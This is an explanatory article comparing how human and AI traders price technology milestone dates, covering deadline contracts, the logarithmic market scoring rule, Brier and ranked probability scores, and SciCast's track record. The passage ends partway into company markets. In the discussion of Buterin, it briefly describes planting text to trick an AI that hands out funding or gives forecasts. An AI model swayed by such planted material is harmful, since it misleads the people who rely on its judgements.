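# How accurately prediction markets forecast technology milestone dates: human traders and AI traders compared

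## How a market prices a date and how its accuracy is measured

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which opened in 1988 and became known for trading on American presidential elections, made the idea familiar. Traders have since bet on film revenues, flu outbreaks, the fall of governments and economic statistics. The theory, which comes from finance, is that many people each know something relevant and can profit by trading on it, so the price comes to reflect their combined knowledge.

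Technology suits such markets because engineers, investors and hobbyists each know something about whether a crewed ship will reach Mars by 2035 or an AI system will pass a given test by next June. These are milestone questions, which are about whether or when a stated technological achievement will occur. AI systems now forecast the answers too, some by stating probabilities and some by trading.

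### Deadline contracts

Because a contract settles as yes or no, traders bet on a date indirectly, through deadline contracts that pay if the milestone arrives by a stated date. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract that pays one dollar if avian flu is confirmed in the United States before 31 March 2011. A contract on a technology milestone, such as a fusion reactor, works the same way.

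Someone must decide afterwards, under the contract's written rules, whether the event happened. This decision is called the contract's resolution. Chen and Pennock point out that prediction markets need an outcome that people can check reliably after the fact, such as the result of an election, rather than something like the quality of a film. Technology milestones often fall in between. For example, people can't trade on "a useful quantum computer" until the rules tie it to a particular test, machine or publication.

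Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a milestone is reached by a deadline, and it trades at 40 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to get back 50 cents on average and buys, while one who puts it at 30% sells. Their orders move the price until the two sides balance. *Working with Event Contracts*, published by the American exchange Kalshi, explains prices to customers by noting that a one-dollar contract on an event with a 40% chance is worth 40 cents on average. This arithmetic is exact for one person's estimate, but traders disagree, and the price at which their orders balance need not be the average of what they believe.

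Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that a market's price can differ widely from its traders' mean belief. He assumed that traders care only about expected winnings, so each stakes a whole budget on Yes or No however slightly their belief differs from the price. At a price of 75 cents, a dollar buys one and a third Yes contracts or four No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so three quarters of the money must be on Yes. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three traders in four therefore think the chance is above 75%. Their mean belief could be as low as 56%, if those three are barely above 75% and the fourth thinks the event impossible, or as high as about 94%, if the three are certain and the fourth is barely below 75%. For a price $\pi$, the range runs from $\pi^2$ to $2\pi-\pi^2$. Manski's example was a real deadline contract on Saddam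 Hussein losing power in Iraq by June 2003, which stood at 75 cents in October 2002.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with traders who dislike risk and stake more the further their belief lies from the price. If a doubling of wealth means the same to a rich trader as to a poor one (economists call this logarithmic utility), a trader with wealth $y$ and belief $q$ buys

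$$x = y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

contracts, a negative number meaning a sale. The amount is proportional to the gap $q-\pi$. Purchases and sales therefore cancel only when $\pi$ equals the mean belief, with richer traders counting for more. Under other common degrees of risk aversion, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that price and mean belief typically stayed within about a percentage point of each other when beliefs were moderately spread. The match worsened when traders disagreed more widely and when the price was close to zero or to a dollar.

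Real traders do not bet everything on a slight disagreement with the price, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz are the better guide to ordinary contracts. But the match they find between price and belief weakens under conditions that are common in technology markets. A contract on a breakthrough ten years off may trade at five cents among people who disagree widely, and interest on locked-up money distorts the price further. Both papers concern only whether the price matches what traders believe. Only a record of settled contracts can show whether those beliefs are accurate.

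### Order books and automated market makers

Most large markets set prices through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. On Polymarket, a real-money market, one person may offer 60 cents for Yes while another offers 40 cents for No. The exchange combines the two payments into a dollar and issues one Yes contract and one No contract, without taking a side or bearing any risk itself.

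Polymarket displays a contract's probability as the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, it shows 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would receive 34. When the gap is wider than ten cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead. This hardly matters for a heavily traded contract. For a rarely traded technology contract, the displayed figure may come from an old trade, and a researcher who copies it will score an old forecast as if it were current. Kalshi also uses an order book, and the example in its *The Orderbook* has a best bid of 71 cents and 5,010 contracts on offer at 74.

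An automated market maker is a program that is always ready to buy or sell contracts, at a price it computes from the contracts traders already hold. Chen and Pennock give two reasons for using one. First, in an order book with few orders, a person with good information may find nobody to trade with. Second, one trader's gain in an order book is another's loss, so a fully rational trader should wonder what a willing counterparty knows, and in theory should not trade at all. An automated market maker can lose money to traders, which gives informed people a reason to trade. Its operator accepts that loss in exchange for their information.

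The standard design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out. Let $q_i$ be the number of contracts on outcome $i$ that traders hold. The price of outcome $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(q_i/b)}{\sum_j \exp(q_j/b)}$$

and a trader whose purchase changes the holdings from $q$ to $q'$ pays $C(q')-C(q)$, where

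$$C(q)=b\,\ln\sum_j \exp(q_j/b).$$

The operator chooses the number $b$, which sets how hard the price is to move.

Suppose $b=100$ and a milestone has two outcomes, Yes and No. Before anyone trades, both quantities are zero, both prices are 50%, and $C$ is $100\ln 2$, about 69.3. The price formula gives 0.6 when $\exp(q/100)=1.5$, so a trader who wants to move Yes to 60% must buy $100\ln 1.5$, or about 40.5, Yes contracts. This raises $C$ to $100\ln 2.5$, about 91.6, and the trader pays the increase, 22.3 dollars, or 55 cents a contract. If the milestone is reached in time, the contracts pay 40.5 dollars, for a profit of 18.2 dollars. If not, the trader loses the 22.3 dollars.

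A trader who believes the chance is exactly 60% does best to stop buying when the price reaches 60 cents. Raising the price to 70 cents would mean buying another 44.2 contracts and paying an average of 65 cents for each, when the trader thinks each is worth only 60.

Hanson derived the design from a scoring rule, a formula that pays a single expert according to the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred. He then let anyone replace the current probability with a new one, provided they paid the previous person's score. In the worked trade, the newcomer collects $100\ln 0.6$ and pays out $100\ln 0.5$ if the milestone arrives, a net gain of 18.2, the same figure as before. Over a series of replacements, all the payments cancel except those for the first and last probabilities, so the operator's loss does not grow with the number of trades. The loss is largest when a market starts at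 50% and ends at 100% on the correct outcome, which costs the operator $b\ln 2$, here about 69.3 dollars. With $m$ outcomes that start equally likely, the maximum loss is $b\ln m$.

There is no formula for choosing $b$. At $b=10$, moving the price from 50% to 60% costs 2.23 dollars, so one enthusiast can swing the market. At $b=1{,}000$ the same move costs 223 dollars, and a mistaken price may go uncorrected because correcting it takes too much capital. Chen and Pennock caution that although the rule rewards truthful trading by someone who trades once, a trader who can return may mislead the others first and profit later by correcting them.

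Papers on AI trading sometimes conflate the two mechanisms. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, says that Polymarket and Kalshi use market scoring rules, but both companies' help pages describe order books. Galanis's experiment does use the logarithmic rule, because a language model cannot easily wait for someone to fill its order and a market maker fills orders immediately.

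### From a date ladder to a distribution

A date ladder is a set of deadline contracts on the same milestone with successive dates. Each contract gives one point on a curve showing the probability that the milestone has arrived by a given date. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a contract on arrival by the end of that year trades at 20 cents, one for the end of 2027 at 35 cents and one for the end of 2028 at 55 cents. The first price gives a 20% chance of arrival in 2026, and subtracting each price from the next gives 15% for 2027 and 20% for 2028.

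| Period | Price of arrival by the end of it | Chance of arrival within it | Chance within it, given no arrival before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2027 | 35% | 15% | 18.75% |
| 2028 | 55% | 20% | about 31% |
| Later or never | no contract | 45% | not defined |

The median arrival date is the point at which the cumulative chance passes 50%. In this example, the chance rises from 35% to 55% during 2028. Assuming it rises evenly, it passes 50% three quarters of the way through the year, in the autumn. The ladder can't be used to calculate an average date, because 45% of the probability lies beyond the last contract and the prices don't show how it is divided between 2029, later years and never. A newspaper report that "the market expects it in 2028" omits this 45% chance of a later date or no arrival at all.

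The last column gives the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived by the end of the year before. If 2026 passes without it, 80 points of probability remain, and the 15 assigned to 2027 are 18.75% of them. If 2027 also passes without it, 65 points remain, and the 20 assigned to 2028 are about 31% of them. Between 2027 and 2028, the unconditional chance rises from 15% to 20%, but the conditional chance rises by well over half. A sceptical trader would want a reason for that jump, such as a scheduled launch or a plant due to open.

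Contracts that trade in separate order books can have inconsistent prices. If the 2027 contract fell to 30 cents while the 2026 contract stood at 35, a trader could buy Yes on 2027 for 30 cents and No on 2026 for 65. The pair costs 95 cents and pays at least a dollar whatever happens, ignoring fees. That profit should attract traders who close the gap, if any are watching the market. An operator can also prevent the inconsistency by making 2026, 2027, 2028 and "later or never" four outcomes of one market under the logarithmic rule, where prices always add up to one. With $b=100$ and equal starting prices, the operator can lose at most $100\ln 4$, about 139 dollars, compared with 208 for three separate yes-or-no markets.

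### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was accurate, so forecasts are judged in groups by their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If 100 contracts trade at 70 cents, about 70 should pay out. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) tested calibration on 1,141 settled markets on the Hypermind exchange. It sorted trades into price bands five percentage points wide and compared the prices in each band with how often the events happened. The average gap was about one percentage point. Only 4% of those markets concerned science, technology or health, so the figure describes forecasting in general.

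A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know almost nothing about which milestones are coming. Suppose 60 of 200 milestone questions end in Yes. Anna gives 30% to every question, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which milestones are more likely than others. Boris gives 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 end in Yes, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 do. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts separate the likely milestones from the unlikely ones.

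The Brier score distinguishes between them. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that gives an event an 80% probability when the market gives it 60%. If the event happens, the AI scores 0.04 and the market 0.16. If it does not, the AI scores 0.64 and the market 0.36. On the imaginary questions, Anna scores 0.21 and Boris 0.09.

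Honesty pays under this score. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and a forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. For an event with a true chance of 70%, saying so earns 0.21 on average, and exaggerating to 90% earns 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The second term, $q(1-q)$, belongs to the question and no forecaster can reduce it, so a score of 0.15 on hard questions may reflect more skill than 0.10 on easy ones.

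Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split the average score into three parts, which is a standard method. The score equals the uncertainty of the question set, plus the calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that do not. Researchers call this last term "resolution", but it is unrelated to the resolution of a contract. When 30% of events happen, the uncertainty is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$. Anna and Boris both have a calibration error of zero. The last term is zero for Anna and 0.12 for Boris, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

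Many reports give a simpler figure, the percentage of correct predictions, counting any forecast above 50% as a Yes. A third forecaster, Clara, says 51% wherever Boris says 90% and 49% wherever he says 10%.

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score | "Correct" predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: 30% on everything | yes | 0.21 | 70% |
| Boris: 90% or 10% | yes | 0.09 | 90% |
| Clara: 51% or 49% | no | 0.242 | 90% |

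Clara ties with Boris by percentage correct, although her probabilities are barely better than a coin flip. Anna gets 70% correct by predicting that no milestone will be met, which works well on any list of ambitious milestones with short deadlines. Servan-Schreiber reports a similar measure alongside the Brier score. It counts a two-outcome market as correctly forecast if the true outcome was the favourite for more than half of the market's life, and 84.1% of Hypermind's two-outcome markets met that standard. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, judge their markets of AI agents by percentage correct, which was 67.6% in the main set-up. Neither figure shows whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.

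Brier scores are reported on two scales. Some reports add up the squared gaps for every outcome, which doubles the score for a two-outcome question. Hypermind's two-outcome markets score 0.249 on this two-sided scale, where pure guessing scores 0.5. The one-sided equivalents are about 0.125 and 0.25, so comparing Hypermind's 0.249 with the more familiar 0.25 would wrongly suggest that its markets did no better than guessing. Servan-Schreiber states which scale applies, but not every report does. A skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the score for guessing, is the same on both scales because the factor of two cancels. For these markets it is 50.2%.

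A market's accuracy score also depends on when the price is taken. Most deadline contracts drift towards zero or one dollar as the deadline nears, so late prices score well even when traders have little foresight. In one analysis, Servan-Schreiber averages the score over every day a market is open. Another analysis, which compares platforms, uses the price halfway through each market's duration.

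### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

A date ladder calls for a score that covers all its deadlines together. The continuous ranked probability score does this. Write $F(x)$ for the forecast chance that the milestone arrives by date $x$, and $y$ for the date on which it did arrive. The score is

$$\int \left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2 dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, observe, this is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast for one date, added up over every possible date. It too is proper, lower is again better, and with dates in years the result is in years. Suppose a milestone arrives at the end of 2027. A forecaster who was certain of the end of 2029 is completely wrong for two years and scores 2. One who split the probability evenly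 between those two dates is half wrong for two years and scores $0.25\times2=0.5$.

The earlier ladder gives a rough version of this score. If the milestone arrives in the middle of 2027, the 2026 contract scores $0.20^2=0.04$, the 2027 contract $0.65^2\approx0.42$ and the 2028 contract $0.45^2\approx0.20$, for a total of about 0.67. A rival ladder of 10%, 60% and 80% would have scored 0.21. The total leaves out dates after 2028, which the ladder does not price. The three contracts also depend on the same arrival date, so they are closer to one test than to three, because a milestone that comes a year early makes several of them wrong at once.

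Many interesting milestones have not been reached yet, so a researcher can score only the forecasts for deadlines that have passed. These scores can show whether traders expected the milestones too early, but not whether their forecasts for later dates are accurate.

Some forecasters are graded by the logarithmic score instead, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that then occurs gets 0.98 on the Brier score, where the worst possible is 1, and 4.6 on the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

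### Who or what is forecasting

Claims that "AI beats the market" or "markets beat AI" can refer to different arrangements. An AI forecaster is an AI system that states probabilities but does not trade. The systems in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Foresight Arena are AI forecasters, although their questions come from Polymarket and the benchmark is the market price.

An AI trader decides for itself which contracts to buy and sell. When it trades in a human market, where people make most of the trading decisions, its results are usually measured as profit or loss. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to profit as a measure of forecasting because an agent with accurate probabilities can lose money through bad timing or oversized bets, and one that bets heavily on near-certain events can profit without any insight.

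In an all-AI market every trader is an AI agent, and the forecast is the price they produce together. Begin and colleagues ran such markets with ten agents, each starting with 100 dollars, under the logarithmic rule with $b=100$. As in the worked trade above, which used the same settings, a single agent spending its whole budget could move a price from 50% to about 82%. Their questions had known answers and concerned common misconceptions. Galanis gave each AI trader private clues to an artificial puzzle. Both studies used laboratory markets, and neither involved forecasting a date.

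A forecasting platform pools the probabilities that its users state. Journalists often call it a prediction market, but its users don't trade, so it has no price, order book or profits.

Five platforms recur in the evidence. Polymarket is a real-money market that mostly lists questions about politics, cryptocurrency and sport. Kalshi also uses real money and, according to Rumage's *What Is Kalshi?*, operates as a federally regulated exchange in the United States. Manifold uses play money and lets users write their own questions. Hypermind, open since 2014, also uses play money, but its best traders share yearly cash prizes of a few thousand euros, and traders who run out of play money get no more. Metaculus is a forecasting platform where users neither trade nor stake anything, and it grades them with the logarithmic score.

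## Three views on who should price technology dates

Someone who wants to know when fusion power or a crewed Mars landing will arrive can look at a price set by human traders, get a forecast from AI systems, or decide that no forecast of such a date deserves much trust. These views overlap. Hanson, who designed the logarithmic rule, made the fullest case for human markets and also listed most of the objections to using them for distant technology.

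### Trust human markets

The argument begins with *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay about central planning in which the economist Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. Much of it is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or where a surplus could cover a shortage. A planning board can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in locally important ways. With prices, no one has to collect it. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users economize, and hardly any of them needs to know why.

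Hayek was explaining how economies coordinate, and others extended his idea to forecasting. Whether a fusion plant runs by 2035 depends partly on published physics, but also on a magnet supplier who is four months late and a project manager who has privately added a year to the schedule. Either can trade on what they know without explaining it to anyone.

Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose them. His argument therefore applies better to milestones that depend on money, parts and schedules than to those that depend on one unsolved problem that a few dozen specialists understand equally well.

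Hanson added an incentive for accuracy. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that academics are rewarded for telling a good story rather than for being right. He proposed "idea futures", a market in claims about science and technology whose prices would serve as the public consensus. In *Idea Futures* (1992), he imagined a coupon, trading at 23 cents, that would pay one dollar if a person landed on Mars by 2020.

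Such a market would also give outsiders a way to be heard. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1915, and most geologists dismissed it for decades. Hanson imagines Wegener offering to bet on his theory at odds that implied at least a 20% chance it would be proved right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave those odds unchallenged.

Hanson also wanted markets to pay for new research. In another of his stories, a foundation spends millions subsidizing a market on the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. The market price implies a 4% chance of a high mass. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment, finds that the chance is at most 0.1%, and quietly bets against a high mass until the price falls to 2.5%. It then publishes, sells once the price drops to 0.7%, and makes $400,000. The story works only in a very large market. At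 those prices the laboratory gains about two and a half cents on each one-dollar contract, so it must tie up some $15 million to earn its $400,000.

Hanson's most general argument is that a market should predict at least as well as any poll or committee alongside it. If a committee were reliably better, traders could profit by copying its forecasts until the price matched them. A defender of human markets can argue that, likewise, if an AI forecaster is more accurate than the price, people will trade on its advice.

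In *Statement on Prediction Markets* (2007), Arrow, Sunder and colleagues said that prediction markets could "substantially improve decision making", though they were writing about forecasting in general. The 25 signatories included Hanson and the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman, Thomas Schelling and Vernon Smith. Hanson later took part in SciCast, a market devoted to science and technology, which he introduced on Overcoming Bias in *Announcing: SciCast*.

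Some defenders of human markets even welcome insider trading. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column of January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that it hurts other traders but should make prices more accurate for everyone who reads them.

### Hand the work to AI

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, accepts most of this and thinks that human attention is the bottleneck. He calls the wider project "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him as saying that the designer starts with a fact someone wants to know and builds a market to get it from traders. Most such facts interest few people. A skilled trader won't spend days on a detailed analysis for a few hundred dollars, and obscure questions attract too few naive traders to win money from.

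A subsidy helps less than one might expect. Buterin's own example, in Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024), is a market with a $50 subsidy. Suppose the operator spends it on an automated market maker under the logarithmic rule. For a yes-or-no question, a maximum loss of $50 means $b\approx72$. If the price stands at 50% and an engineer correctly puts the chance at 70%, moving the price there earns her on average

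$$72\left(0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)\approx 5.9$$

dollars. No engineer will give up an afternoon for six dollars. Buterin's answer is that AI systems work for less than a dollar an hour, know as much as an encyclopedia and can search the web, so thousands of them would take up the question.

Thousands of AI traders would have to share the same $50, though. If a thousand of them split it evenly, each would get five cents, which pays for three minutes of work at a dollar an hour. Buterin grants that the reward on any single question may be tiny, but he expects the money to come from building one AI that predicts well in general and running it on a huge number of questions, which he thinks could be worth millions. By November 2024 he was suggesting that AI could get reasonably good information from markets with only $10 of trading.

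For technology dates, this would mean a date ladder for every obscure component and laboratory record, including many that no human market would list. Subsidizing 200 such contracts at $50 each would cost at most $10,000. Buterin (2024), in *Vitalik: From Prediction Markets to Information Finance*, expects many markets to mix people and AI, especially when a minor question suddenly becomes a major one.

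The argument depends on AI traders having access to the relevant information. In the fusion example, no website reports that the magnets are late. Because AI traders cost little to run, they can search neglected planning documents and check whether two contracts have inconsistent prices, but they can't find out something that only the supplier knows. Buterin's proposal is therefore most persuasive when the evidence has been published but nobody has read it.

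### Let AI forecasters replace the market

Some people go further and question the need for a market once AI systems forecast well. Averaging several systems' probabilities is cheaper than running an exchange. In the same January column, Alexander considered the possibility that prediction markets existed only to prepare the way for "AI superforecasters", by providing training data, a testing ground and prize money. After that, he wrote, the markets could decline into sports casinos. He expected such forecasters in 2027.

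Alexander would keep the trading but replace all the human traders with bots. Once bots can consider a question "for pennies", he would have them trade in play-money markets and treat their consensus as he would treat that of a perfectly designed real-money market among people.

Dan Schwarz, writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), argues for doing without prediction markets. Schwarz set up Google's current internal prediction market and was chief technology officer of Metaculus. He now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, so he stands to gain if readers agree with him. He argues that good forecasts already exist but few people use them. Many people ask chatbots for advice, however, and the answers contain forecasts whether or not they include a probability. A chatbot can also explain its reasoning, take follow-up questions and discuss questions too vague for a market contract.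 And an AI forecaster needs no trading partners, so it avoids thin trading and disputed settlements.

Much of Schwarz's argument concerns usefulness rather than accuracy. He predicts that readers will prefer the answer from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to Polymarket's probabilities "even if it is less accurate". Even if he is right, that preference is no reason to believe Claude's date for fusion power. He also concedes that a public price gives everyone the same number to argue about, which private conversations can't do.

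Buterin has warned against relying on a single AI to hand out funding, because applicants would plant text designed to trick it into paying them. He prefers an open market where anyone can submit a model, because the models differ and outsiders can profit by catching errors (The Daily Hodl, 2025). Similarly, if everybody consulted one AI for forecasts, a company that benefits from an early date could publish material written to mislead it. Buterin has a financial interest in prediction markets as an investor in Polymarket (The Block, *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*).

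### Doubt both

Hanson set out most of the premises of the sceptical view in *Idea Futures*, though the view has no founding text. He wrote that a claim is hard for a market to handle if it takes a long time or a lot of money to settle, may never be settled, stirs strong emotions, has lopsided odds, or interests few traders. A contract on human-level AI or a Mars colony could have all of these problems.

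Wording causes trouble even on simple questions. Alexander describes how traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. The people who vote on Polymarket's disputes changed sides several times over whether his jacket counted. "Human-level AI" is far harder to define than a suit. A stricter rule can give traders a clear ruling but make the contract useless, because it settles a question that few decision-makers were asking. For example, Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model settle by a leaderboard on which users vote for the answers they prefer, and Schwarz argues that this is not a credible measure of which model is best.

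Another problem is a shortage of traders. Around 1990, Hanson asked about science bets in Britain and learned that bookmakers saw little demand and accepted such bets mainly for publicity. They liked bets on UFOs and yetis and avoided cold fusion. Schwarz finds that even on the questions he considers useful, most of the money on Polymarket and Kalshi goes to contracts that settle within 90 days.

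If the sceptics are right, the lack of feedback is the most damaging problem. Hanson says that fools don't dominate commodity markets because most people who play them lose their stake and quit within a year. Bad traders can only be driven out this way if contracts settle. One of his examples of a forecaster who deserved to be taken seriously was Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist who placed about 150 bets on the weather over six months and won 80% of them. A trader who specializes in fusion may see only one or two contracts settle in a year, and would need at least 75 years to build a record as long.

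AI traders have the same problem, because their developers also need resolved questions to learn which agents are good. An agent can practise on thousands of short-term contracts about elections and interest rates, but anyone who relies on it must then assume that the skill carries over to forecasting a breakthrough in 2040.

Hanson replied that people buy forty-year bonds without planning to hold them for forty years, and that a trader can likewise sell a long contract whenever the price moves. He also suggested that conditional contracts could tie a distant question to nearer ones that research can settle. To save on judging costs, he proposed a lottery that would cancel most small markets and enlarge the stakes in the rest enough to pay for a proper ruling.

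The lottery reduces the cost of judging but doesn't shorten the wait. A trader can get paid sooner by reselling, but her earnings then depend on what the next buyer believes, and the milestone may still be decades away. Hanson admits that less news arrives each year in a long market, so traders have less to earn, and that someone might hold the price at a wrong level until better-informed traders give up. He also notes that few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it.

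His best reply is that a committee asked about 2040 faces the same vague wording and the same long wait, and its members lose nothing if they are wrong. The sceptics' argument is therefore a reason to put less weight on anyone's date, and it gives little support to using expert panels as a substitute.

### Where the views part

Much of the dispute is about facts, and the first to check is the record of human traders. If their prices on settled technology contracts matched what happened, the sceptics' premises matter less than the sceptics suppose. AI milestones are a harder test, because progress has surprised many forecasters while people inside the laboratories had early knowledge to trade on. Hanson's theory implies that prices should have reflected some of that knowledge.

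The sceptics disagree with everyone else about long horizons. Their case is weaker if accuracy falls only slowly as deadlines get further away, or if better contract designs can make up for the wait for contracts to resolve.

The proposals to use AI depend on how well AI systems forecast. Buterin's requires them to improve on prices in markets with few traders, while replacing human markets requires them to forecast at least as well as busy markets do. Forecasting skill alone may not make human markets more accurate, because an AI trader can bet badly or know only what the price already reflects.

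Alexander's play-money markets also raise the question of whether AI agents can pool knowledge among themselves. If a thousand copies of one model have read the same web pages, they may all make the same mistake, and trading with each other would not correct it.

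## How accurate human markets have been on technology questions

### SciCast

The most direct test of human traders on technology questions is SciCast, the play-money market in which Hanson took part. George Mason University ran it from November 2013 to 2015 with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In *Question Authority*, IEEE Spectrum invited its readers, many of them engineers, to use SciCast to bet on solar power, exascale computers, drones and the Google Lunar XPrize, a contest to land a robot on the Moon. By May 2015, more than 11,000 people had registered and made about 129,000 forecasts on 1,275 questions, according to the university's *SciCast Annual Report* (2015). About a quarter of the 245 users who answered a survey on their education held a doctorate.

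SciCast used Hanson's logarithmic rule. Users entered a new probability instead of trading contracts, and the program calculated how many points they stood to win or lose. Trading was thin, with users making about 240 forecasts a day across around 600 open questions, or one forecast per question every two and a half days on average.

On yes-or-no questions, SciCast had an average Brier score of 0.240 on the two-sided scale, or 0.12 on the one-sided scale. That is a skill score of 52% relative to guessing 50% on every question, close to the 50.2% that Hypermind's traders reached on questions mostly about politics and economics. But guessing 50% is a weak baseline. If 14% of the questions resolved Yes, forecasting 14% for every question would also score 0.12.

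People usually repeat a stronger claim about SciCast. IARPA's one-page programme summary, *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, reports that independent testing found SciCast "exceeds current accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%", without naming the benchmarks. The same figure appears in George Mason University's launch notice from January 2014, before SciCast could have had much of a record. In that notice, it refers to the margin over a simple average of forecasts in a two-year test on geopolitical questions, which the team had worked on before it turned to technology. IARPA's figure may come from a separate evaluation, but the team's own final figure for science and technology is about half as large. George Mason University found SciCast 18–23% more accurate than an average of its users' estimates, and it beat that average on about seven questions in ten.

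For this baseline, the team took a simple average of the estimates users entered in what SciCast called Safe Mode. Users had the market price to guide them, so the average already contained some of the market's information, and the market might have beaten an independent poll by a wider margin. But the comparison doesn't show whether the market would beat a panel of specialists or an extrapolated trend, which is what a company would probably use if it had no market.

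The scores also come only from questions that settled quickly. When the university compiled its figures, 624 of the 1,275 questions were still open. *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) reports 619 completed questions, all of which must have opened and settled within about 18 months. When SciCast launched, its traders gave Amazon a slightly better than 50% chance of delivering packages by drone by the end of 2017, but its funding ran out more than two years before that deadline.

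SciCast also tested whether rewards would improve its forecasts. In *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report that small payments for activity sharply increased trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. *SciCast Pays Huge*, a post on Hanson's blog, then announced gift cards for accuracy, with $2,250 for each of the 15 most accurate users and $225 for each of the next 135. Forecasts on more than 300 questions counted towards the prizes only in alternate months. In those months, a question attracted three times as many forecasts as in the other months, and each forecast carried about fifteen times as much information.

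Twardy puts SciCast's average error at 0.3 in general and 0.1 with prizes, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The prizes may not explain all of the difference. George Mason University acknowledges that the questions outside the prize experiment were all longer-term and attracted little trading, so the comparison is partly between near dates and distant ones.

### How a bet on one technology moved the price of another

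SciCast was unusual in letting users link questions. In an example from the launch notice, forecasters link a question about bee colony losses to one about the cherry harvest. Anyone who then raises the forecast of colony losses automatically lowers the forecast for the harvest.

A link consists of conditional probabilities. Suppose traders see a 50% chance that American regulators will issue drone rules in time. They put the chance of drone deliveries by the end of 2017 at 60% if the rules come and 40% if they don't, which makes 50% overall. An engineer who thinks the rules matter more raises the 60% to 80%. The overall chance of deliveries becomes

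$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.6.$$

If news from Washington then pushes the chance of the rules from 50% to 90%, the price of deliveries rises to

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.4=0.76,$$

although nobody has placed a new bet on deliveries. The link also works in reverse. A trader who raises the chance of deliveries raises the chance of the rules as well, because a world with deliveries is more likely to be one in which the rules came.

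The engineer's bet counts only if regulators issue the rules; otherwise the program cancels it. When a trader moves a conditional probability from $p$ to $x$, she receives $b\ln(x/p)$ points if both events happen. With $b=100$, and if the rules are issued, the engineer gains about 29 points if the deliveries happen and loses about 69 if they don't. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule under which such a bet leaves the price of the condition unchanged. An engineer can therefore bet on how regulation would affect drones without also betting on whether regulators will issue the rules.

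Conditional bets are in principle very useful for technology questions, where one milestone often depends on another. SciCast had 494 links among 655 questions by May 2015, but conditional bets usually made up less than 5% of all bets until a contest paid for them near the end. The accuracy figures therefore mostly describe ordinary bets on single questions. The experiments that Laskey and colleagues report measured how much time and memory the program needed to keep track of linked bets, not whether the links made prices more accurate.

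SciCast also had difficulty with dates. It could divide the future into a few broad periods, but one question about flu was meant to let forecasters choose any of about 30 weeks. That many options were awkward to handle in a single question and nearly impossible once the question was linked to others. The team designed a tree that divided years into months, weeks and days, so that a trader could bet on a year without setting a price for each day in it. The project ended before the team could test the tree's performance or offer it to users.

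### Company markets on launch dates

Markets inside companies should be well suited to forecasting launch dates, because the people who know about a delay work there. Hanson wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2008) that several hundred organizations were using prediction markets to forecast sales, project completion dates and other quantities, and that the number had been doubling every year. Most of these markets had only several traders each.

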